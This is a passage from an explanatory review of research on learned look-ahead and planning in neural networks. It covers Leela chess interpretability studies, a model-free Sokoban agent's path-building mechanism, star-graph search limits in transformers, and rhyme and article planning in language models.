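The first 100 searches produced half the total gain, and each later increase took ten times as much searching for a smaller improvement. If Jones's exchange rate applied here, replacing the largest search with a single pass would take about 18,000 times more training, or more than 120 years on Braun's machine. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to chess, and a network this small probably couldn't make use of that much training.

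### Where the computation went

In all of these chess experiments, search supplied most of what the policy learned. Monroe and colleagues say that generating games takes by far the most computation in the AlphaZero process, because it usually requires hundreds of network evaluations per position. They avoided this computation by reusing games from an earlier Leela run, which had searched 600 positions for each move. Monroe and Chalmers trained their 2024 network on 500 million such games of about 200 positions each. At 600 evaluations per position, generating those games could have taken up to 60 trillion evaluations.

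Braun's run was much smaller but split its computation between search and training in a similar way. It ran an estimated 100 billion search simulations and trained the network on 836.6 million positions, counting repeats, or about 120 simulations per position. Even if training on a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating one, search used about 40 times as much as training.

In the DeepMind timings, Stockfish spent about 766 million seconds on the training data. As a player, the same version of Stockfish averaged 1.525 seconds per move and the transformer 0.057, a difference of 1.468 seconds. By a rough calculation, the transformer would have to play about 520 million moves, or 13 million games of 40 moves, to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the data. This is close to the number of positions in the training data, as expected when the training examples come from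 search. The calculation leaves out the time needed to train the network, and the transformer would still be 412 points weaker than Stockfish.

Removing search doesn't always make a player faster. In the same tests, Leela took 117 milliseconds per move when it chose by value without search, because the program evaluated the legal moves one at a time. With a full search of 400 simulations, it took 116 milliseconds and played 440 points better. It was much faster only when it chose by policy alone, which took 4.3 milliseconds.

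These results show that a network with 15 or 16 layers can play chess well in positions it has never seen. A fixed number of serial steps therefore doesn't prevent strong play, which answers one part of the argument about limited compute. The results are much weaker evidence about what training would produce without help from search, because the good moves came from the engine or the self-play loop and the network learned to reproduce them. Miłosz and colleagues did self-play training without search, but they started from a network that had already learned from search. The ratings also don't show whether the network chooses its move within a pass by recognising patterns or by representing future moves.

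## Whether networks learn to look ahead internally

Researchers have examined networks' activations to find out whether they represent future moves. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a particular fact, such as a future move, from those activations. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations with those from another input and measure how much the output changes. In *ablation*, they remove part of the network's computation, usually by setting it to zero. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses it.

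The most detailed results come from two game-playing networks. One is Leela's policy network, which runs its layers once per chess move. The other plays the puzzle game Sokoban and runs the same few layers several times per move.

### A follow-up move inside a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer, 109-million-parameter version of Leela's policy network. They used it without tree search, so each move came from a single forward pass. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved.

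In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes to h4.

The puzzles came from a Lichess collection of 900,000, each with only one winning first move. Jenner and colleagues removed those in which a tiny network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave every correct move at least 50 percent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. Sacrifices like the one on g6 are common among them, and the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent, compared with 47 percent in the original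 collection. This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but it also means the results don't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

For the patching experiment, the researchers made an altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but had little effect on the tiny network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy. Replacing the activations on the follow-up's landing square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so this drop would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square with no special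 role averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

The altered square matters most in the early layers, the follow-up move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the last layers.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, help explain this order. A head labelled L12H12 often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

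Many other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they blocked information leaving the follow-up's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of their puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This result is hard to explain as a reaction to the current board, because the blocked information concerns a piece that has not yet reached the square.

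A probe identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random parameters. Accuracy this high is possible partly because the selected puzzles have only one good line.

All these effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 did more damage than removing the one that usually matters. Jenner and colleagues do not have a full description of the algorithm. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they say might be called search.

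The network can do this in 15 layers partly because it seems to attach information about future moves to the squares of the current board, instead of storing each future position separately as the search in the 48-layer example did. Each layer outputs 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total, and details of several future moves can share them. Looking ahead along one or two promising lines this way needs much less memory than storing a tree of complete positions.

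### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for evidence that the same network represents moves further in the future, up to the seventh move counting both players' moves (the player's fourth). The evidence weakened for later moves. For the seventh move, patching had a small but detectable effect, and a probe did only slightly better than on a network with random parameters. Cruz suggests that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

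The effects also depended on which squares the moves shared. They were usually strongest when the opponent captured on the square where the player's piece had just landed and the player then moved somewhere else. L12H12 responds to this pattern whether it occurs in the first three moves of a line or later. One component can therefore handle several stages of a line in the same layer, so unlike in the 48-layer example, the network does not have to learn a separate simulator for each move.

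L12H12 is not a general look-ahead mechanism, though. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a new square, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also matters most in lines that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. The network seems to have learned several specialised ways to look ahead, since a single procedure that worked for any position would probably depend less on such details.

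The results for the opponent's moves are hard to explain in both studies. Cruz could read these moves from the activations with probes, but patching their squares had little effect on the network's choice. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles. They also mention that the player's first move may look no worse when the opponent's best reply is removed from consideration.

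Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternatives. The test required puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each and had a clear continuation for both, with the player's moves landing on different squares. Only about 600 of some 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. When Cruz patched the landing square of a later move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely.

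One would expect this result if the network chose between two lines according to what follows in each. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so weakening one line automatically strengthens the other. The experiment shows that the network represents follow-ups to two different moves and that both affect its choice, but not that it estimates a result for each line and compares them. The sample was also small, and in at least half of the puzzles one of the two moves was noticeably more likely from the start. Cruz concedes that the methods cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

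### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network that finds a winning line by looking ahead may still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same Leela network with an extended version of the *logit lens*, a method that switches off the contributions of later layers and converts the unfinished result into move probabilities. Choosing moves from the unfinished result after layer 11 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14) gave a rating of 1,117, and the last three layers raised this to 2,268.

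In some puzzles, however, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. Using filters like Jenner and colleagues', the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the winning line after the first move, but it did not choose the first move.

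The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe found that square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. The key weight in L12H12 also still mattered. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8 percent, and setting that weight to zero cut the probability to 1.0 percent.

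A sacrifice occurred in 87.3 percent of the puzzles where the network found the winning move and then dropped it, and in 68.3 percent the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. In 63.4 percent, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have displaced it.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to favour safe play. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score qualities such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safer moves. They then used a technique called steering, adjusting the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

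Steering may have done more than uncover suppressed solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6 percent to about 92.4. The newly solved puzzles included about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Since the answer to a puzzle is often an aggressive move, making a network more aggressive will probably help even where it had not found the solution. The result supports the idea that a preference for safety displaced many correct answers, but the 71.7 percent figure may overstate how many.

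Leela's training search, when run on the forgotten puzzles, gave the winning move an average of 93.1 percent of the visits, so the preference did not come from a training target that rewarded the wrong move in these positions. More likely, the network learned to prefer safe moves because they are usually right in its training games, and carried this preference over to unusual positions where a sacrifice wins.

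The researchers also used Leela's value output to compare the positions after the winning move and after the move the network chose. The winning move scored higher in 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, so a player choosing by value would have solved nearly all of them. The policy, however, chooses its move in a single forward pass, where look-ahead influences the choice but learned habits can outweigh it.

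### A puzzle agent trained without a planner

Leela's policy learned from the visit counts of a tree search, so its look-ahead may have developed because the network had to match the search's results. Agents that learn Sokoban from reward alone are a better test of what training produces without a search to imitate.

In Sokoban, the player tries to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Going straight for the nearest target often blocks another box's route.

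Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent, DRC(3,3), in 2019. The name stands for a "deep repeated" network with three layers that run three times before every move, giving nine layers of sequential computation. The agent carries its activations over to the next move. Its training is model-free and includes no planning program. Guez and colleagues argued that it had nevertheless learned to plan, because it learned from little data, handled new levels well and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. On Sokoban, it performs about as well as or better than MuZero, which uses tree search. But this evidence came from behaviour, which a good set of heuristics might also produce.

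To give the agent extra time, researchers show it the same position repeatedly without carrying out the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent, with 1.29 million parameters, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six of these "thinking steps" at the start, which add 54 layers of sequential computation, increased its success rate by 4.7 percent. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions and shrank slightly after 16 steps.

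The extra time mostly prevented early mistakes. Without thinking steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early in levels that it solved only with them.

### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent's activations. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. For every square on the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones that used the picture of the board.

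Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually trace connected routes from the boxes to the targets, though sometimes with a gap. Bush and colleagues saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once, which resembles a parallel search from both ends.

The agent also seemed to revise bad plans. In one level, the arrows first marked a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, the agent swapped the targets it had assigned to different boxes. These are individual examples, not a measured rate, so the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it has them. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate predictions of what it later did.

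The researchers next tried to change the agent's plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they used the patterns their probes had found to erase the short route from the activations and mark the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the agent solve the level the long way in 90.1 to 98.8 percent of cases when they changed its own route, and in 56.2 to 80.6 percent when they changed the route of a box. Random changes of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

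All 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 simple designs. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on 24,000 cases from difficult levels. On average, changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The rate rose to 82.5 percent when they excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box and counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked. In most cases, the agent returned to a better plan as soon as the researchers stopped interfering. Their probe also predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy.

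### Pacing to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and found that most began within the first five steps, before the agent had committed to a plan.

Most of the cycles in which the agent paces appear to give it time to plan. Its plans were worse than usual when a cycle began, and they improved faster during cycles than at comparable times in other games. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a game eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles. New agents, trained with the option of waiting in place for a smaller penalty than moving, replaced much of the pacing with waiting.

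Finishing a level earns 10 points and six steps of pacing lose 0.6, so the pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points (ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes). The rat at the fork faces the same trade-off when it pauses. Training on reward produced behaviour that fits a rule for when to pause, although nobody programmed one. The network does a fixed amount of computation per step, so the agent gets more by taking extra steps.

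### How the agent builds a route

The algorithm behind these plans is now partly known. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan from the activations without a probe. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 record planned paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

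To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

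The agent builds a path in small pieces:

1. When a level begins, the network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent as the ends of possible paths.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each path by a square at a time. If a path already moves a box right onto a square, the kernel marks the next square to the right. Other kernels work backward from the targets, and weaker ones make turns.
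3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares, which allows a different path to grow.
4. When two paths conflict, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other.

If a route is 20 squares long and each run through the three layers adds one square at each end, the two halves meet after 10 runs. A path growing only from the box would need 20. At three runs per move, the route is complete during the agent's fourth move. An agent that has to push a box before then is acting on an unfinished plan, which helps explain why thinking steps and pacing are useful near the start of a level.

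The kernels encode how each action changes a box's position, so they contain part of a model of the game. "Model-free" therefore describes how the agent was trained, and the finished network may still contain a model.

The agent applies the same kernels to every part of the board, so it can handle some levels much larger than those it trained on. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, and tested the agent on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor level up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. A general route-finding program would not fail at a particular length. Paths in the original network probably became too weak over long distances, because multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 in the later study made longer paths stable enough for the agent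 to solve a 40 × 40 level.

### One pass compared with repeated layers

Leela has 15 layers with separate parameters, and the version in these studies carries nothing over from one move to the next. The Sokoban agent runs only nine layers of computation per move, but it keeps its unfinished plan between moves and has run 45 layers after five moves. Its plans reach about 50 steps ahead, while Leela's look-ahead is barely detectable seven moves ahead.

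The architecture probably explains some of this difference, but the games also differ. Sokoban has no opponent, and most steps in a plan move a box one square further in the same direction. In chess, the opponent chooses every second move, and a single move can change the value of pieces across the whole board. A fifty-step Sokoban plan is therefore not seven times as hard to make as a seven-move chess plan.

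A network can represent a plan without repeating its layers. Both groups of Sokoban researchers also found plans in a network that runs a fixed series of layers only once per move. Repeating layers does let an agent keep improving a plan when it has more time, and it lets the network reuse one set of weights for every step. Together, these points support Millidge's view that networks without loops are poorly suited to long searches, but not the stronger claim that such networks only react.

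### Look-ahead, comparison and objectives

A network that looks ahead is a learned optimizer only if it also chooses among options using an objective it represents. The six studies provide good evidence that networks look ahead, limited evidence that they compare options, and almost no evidence that they score those options with an explicit objective.

| Study | Look-ahead | Comparison of options | Explicit objective |
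|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Yes, in selected chess puzzles | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz | Yes, but very weak by the seventh move | Later moves in two lines affect the choice | Not tested |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* | Yes, even when the final choice ignores it | Not tested | The policy often disagrees with the network's own value output |
| Bush and colleagues | Yes, as routes for boxes and the agent | Examples of revised plans | Not shown |
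| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Yes, up to 50 steps ahead | No competing complete plans found | Searched for a value for each plan and found none |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Yes, with part of the mechanism | Conflicting paths suppress one another | Targets start paths, but no score for whole plans |

The Sokoban researchers disagree mainly about what to call the agent's method. Bush and colleagues call it planning and compare it to a search from both ends. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, from explicit search. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. They found no representation of each plan's value, and the levels where thinking helped were not those where A* had to examine many possibilities. However, they admit that the agent might search with a different heuristic,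 and a single kind of probe could miss a representation of value.

The mechanism found in 2025 lies between these descriptions. The agent tries partial paths and selects among them by removing those that hit obstacles and letting stronger paths suppress weaker ones. But as far as the published analysis shows, a path wins because its activations are higher, not because the network predicts that it will earn more reward. The goal provides the places from which paths grow backward and isn't used to rank finished plans.

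These results rule out the strongest version of the view that limited compute favours learned reactions, because training produced look-ahead in a 15-layer network and in a small recurrent agent that never had a planner to imitate. The weaker version is better supported, since neither network appears to examine many complete alternatives. Leela follows one or two promising lines using specialised heads, and the Sokoban agent extends a few paths in parallel. Both methods need far fewer computational resources than the exhaustive tree that used up the memory in the 48-layer example after two moves. In Leela, learned habits can also override the results of look-ahead. The computing limit seems to have affected the kind of look-ahead that developed more than whether it developed.

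The Sokoban agent gives the compression argument some support. A few small kernels, reused at every square and in every run, replace an enormous list of responses to particular levels, and they still work on some boards larger than any in training. Hubinger and colleagues expected something close to this for tasks that vary in their details but keep the same structure. But the agent's designers built this reuse into the network by repeating its layers and applying the same weights to every square. Leela shares weights across squares but not across layers, and the evidence suggests that it relies on a collection of specialised mechanisms. Pressure towards short descriptions may therefore produce a general planning procedure mainly when the architecture makes one easy to express. The procedure that developed in Sokoban is compact, but researchers have not been able to find an objective in it.

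## How far ahead language models plan without written reasoning

Leela and the Sokoban agent each learned a single game. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in text on many subjects, and it can usually write out its reasoning before it answers. *Latent planning* is planning that takes place in a model's activations, without written steps. Researchers have looked for it with puzzles in which the first move depends on a chain of later ones, and with sentences in which an early word must fit a later one.

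### A puzzle with no clue at the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a route-finding puzzle on what later work calls a star graph. Several branches of equal length leave a central point, and the task is to get from the centre to the end of one branch. In this small example, the centre is 5 and the target is 9:

- 5 – 12 – 8 – 3
- 5 – 7 – 1 – 9
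- 5 – 4 – 6 – 2

The model receives only the nine links, in random order (8–3, 5–7, 6–2, 1–9, 5–12, 4–6, 7–1, 12–8, 5–4), together with the centre (5) and the target (9). The correct first move is to 7, but 12 and 4 look the same from the centre. The quickest way to choose is to work backwards from the target: 9 links to 1, 1 to 7, and 7 to the centre. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so a branch with three points takes three steps in sequence. The labels change at random from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old puzzles doesn't help. A random guess at the first move is right a third of the time.

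Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 such puzzles to write the whole route, starting from the centre. Both kinds of model learned the training puzzles perfectly but did no better than guessing on new puzzles of the same shape.

This happens because, in standard training, a model predicts each point of the route with the correct earlier points in view. Given a route that begins 5, 7, the model can find the next point, 1, with a single lookup and ignore the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. When they gave trained models a random first move, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if it led away from the target.

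Because of the cheat, a model can learn to plan only from the first move, and one wrong lookup makes that move wrong. Suppose a model could use any of 10 operations at each step, and only one is right. A three-step puzzle then has 10³ = 1,000 combinations of operations and a five-step puzzle has 100,000, with only one combination in each puzzle giving correct answers. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the route backwards from the target, finding each point took one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task.

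### How many steps models can trace

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first move, so the Clever Hans cheat could not arise. They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth and gave it no information about the intermediate steps. They trained the smallest model, a transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, from scratch. They also took larger, already trained models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and fine-tuned them on the puzzles. They tested GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning, because OpenAI does not offer it for that model, and with written reasoning switched off.

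| Model | Preparation | Deepest puzzles solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The puzzles had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. To compare them, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score,

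skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. A depth counts as solved if the model was clearly better than chance with at least one number of branches, so the same entry in the table can stand for quite different performances. At five steps, GPT-4o scored 0.96 or more with four of the five numbers of branches and failed with the other one, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded with only two. GPT-5.4 with examples averaged 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. On six-step puzzles with two branches it scored 0.66, which means it was right 83 percent of the time.

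Models trained on the puzzles first learned to name any point next to the centre, which gives the same accuracy as guessing. Their accuracy then either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed where it was while they memorised the training puzzles. The small transformer did not get past three steps even with 16 or 32 layers. Puzzle size doesn't explain the failures either, since GPT-4o could solve puzzles with ten branches of three points (31 points in all) but not puzzles with two branches of six (13 points).

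The larger models became much more reliable, although they gained little depth, which is the result Xu and colleagues emphasise. Counting only the deepest solved puzzle misses this improvement. With three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, average skill at five steps was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.4, a version 19 months newer. The study includes no models newer than GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026.

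### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues got different results when they tested models on puzzles deeper than those they had trained on. Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned only on five-step puzzles, beat chance on puzzles of up to eight steps, although no model fine-tuned directly on six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the overall limit, but they also report that GPT-4o beat chance up to four steps beyond its training depth of five, which would make the limit nine. A model can therefore apply a method to puzzles too deep for it to have discovered the method by training on them.

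Models are also limited in how well they can carry out the method. Of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers, 95 percent were points on the correct branch but too far out. In the small example, the equivalent error would be answering 1 instead of 7. The model had apparently traced the route back from the target and stopped too soon.

Written reasoning made much deeper puzzles easy. Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models and the small transformer to write the route back from the target, ending with the first move. The Qwen models needed only about 20 training updates to solve 20-step puzzles almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved them, except those with ten branches. However, this experiment changed two things at once. The models could read back each result they had written, and the training examples taught them the method step by step.

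Another experiment partly separates these effects. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write the steps, then removed them from its training examples one by one until it had to answer directly. It could then solve six-step puzzles with two branches perfectly, twice the depth it had reached without being taught. With three to five branches, it still managed only three steps, so it seems to have lacked the capacity to use the method on wider puzzles.

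Saparov, Pawar and colleagues got much deeper planning from a network of only six layers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). They trained it on varied graphs, with every depth from 1 to 20 steps equally common, and it chose the next step almost perfectly at every depth. Xu and colleagues credit this work with showing planning at least 15 steps deep. They argue that mixing depths lets a network learn the method gradually, because a network that can do one lookup already solves the easiest puzzles, and adding a second lookup solves slightly harder ones. With 10 possible operations per step, finding five correct ones one at a time takes at most 50 attempts, compared with up to 100,000 for finding all five together.

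This largely reconciles Saparov and colleagues' success with the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found. Transformers can carry out deep plans, but they rarely learn how if they train on only one depth and learn only from the final answer. Some of Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzles had four points per branch, one more than Xu and colleagues' small transformer could handle. Mixed depths may not explain the whole difference, though. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, while the small transformer had 100,000. Saparov and colleagues' network could also use information from anywhere in the input when processing each token, whereas ordinary language models can use only what came earlier.

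### Why six layers can cover 20 steps

Saparov and colleagues' network looks so far ahead by joining short routes into longer ones. In the small example, one layer could record that 9 links to 1 and that 1 links to 7. The next layer could combine these facts and store at 9 that 7 is two steps away. A further layer could join two-step routes into four-step routes. The distance can double with each layer, so five doublings cover up to 32 steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with L layers can look 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead on such graphs, or 33 steps with eight layers.

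The network in the earlier 48-layer example could look only six moves ahead because it simulated each move from the position before it. In a graph puzzle, every link is in the prompt, so the network can work out the end of a route before it knows the beginning. In chess, the position after the fourth move depends on the first three, and the network isn't given the later positions in advance. Doubling therefore shows that a network with few layers can follow some long chains, but probably not that it could look 20 moves ahead in a game.

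The training data also had to be unusual. When Saparov and colleagues used ordinary random graphs, most of which needed only one or two steps, the network did badly on five-step cases even though some had appeared in training. A network trained on depths up to 12 solved cases at depths 13 and 14 but none deeper. Larger graphs were much harder to learn, and using larger networks did not fix this. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier to learn, but large graphs remained difficult. Ordinary text presumably contains problems of many depths, which should help a language model, but the deep ones may be too rare to teach it a method that works at any depth.

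These results suggest that shallow planning is due partly to training, not only to limited runtime compute. A fixed number of layers limits what a network can do, but the small transformer failed at four steps whether it had 8, 16 or 32 layers. As Hubinger and colleagues anticipated, its main difficulty was that a search procedure doesn't improve the answer at all until much of it is in place.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

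The star graph tests planning on an artificial task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

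To look inside the model, the researchers built a simplified copy whose parts, called *features*, are easier to interpret. Each feature tends to respond to one concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the real model, it tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because "like a" leads naturally to an animal but not to a habit.

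The researchers also changed the features to insert words that the model had not planned. After a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", inserting "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. The change had this effect only when made at the line break. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the model evidently wrote towards the inserted word even though it broke the rhyme. The intervention might have been strong enough to override any check for rhyme.

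Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the method may have missed the features. The study therefore shows that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

### "A" or "an"

Planning even one word ahead can affect which word a model writes next. The LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of a model asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", the model needs to have already planned to write "astronomer".

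Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this idea into a test, with a stricter definition of planning than most earlier work used. A model plans a word, on their definition, if it has an internal representation of the word that does two things:

- it causes the model to write the word later (forward planning);
- it causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning).

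A future word may be readable from a model's activations even if the model isn't planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, although a probe could easily predict the numbers to come. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but it would write "is" for any capital, so the early representation would not affect that choice.

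Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", but "a" is more common than "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an" correctly, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases where it was correct.

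The researchers then found features that represent the planned word and changed them. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five improved the models' choices in cases they had got wrong, while boosting random features did not. The changes made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", which the models could choose by default.

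An "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" by association alone, without the model working back from the planned word. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again but kept other features from responding. The benefit largely disappeared, which suggests that the planned word normally acts through separate features for choosing the article. A second task gave similar evidence. After a prompt in which one of five dogs remains, the model has to write "is" because the coming number is 1. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

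### Whether planning needs 14 billion parameters

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had planning features, and boosting those features helped, so 14 billion parameters is the size at which this planning became reliable in one family of models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding a pattern for a different rhyme to the activations at the end of a poem's first line. One model originally continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the pattern for the "light" rhyme added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

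Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and asked the models to complete them. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. This would be expected if they had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, but the subject of the line could also explain it. A second line about birds, for example, may lead to "sing" whether or not the model planned the rhyme.

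In Hanna and Ameisen's rhyming experiments, the Qwen models showed forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. Usually the model generated most of the line, detected that the end was near, and then took the rhyme sound from the first line.

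The two studies used different standards. Maar and colleagues counted any tendency above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the new line suited the new rhyme better than the old line did. The evidence is therefore good that small models store a rhyme in advance, but mixed on whether they shape the whole line to reach it.

### Words ahead and steps deep

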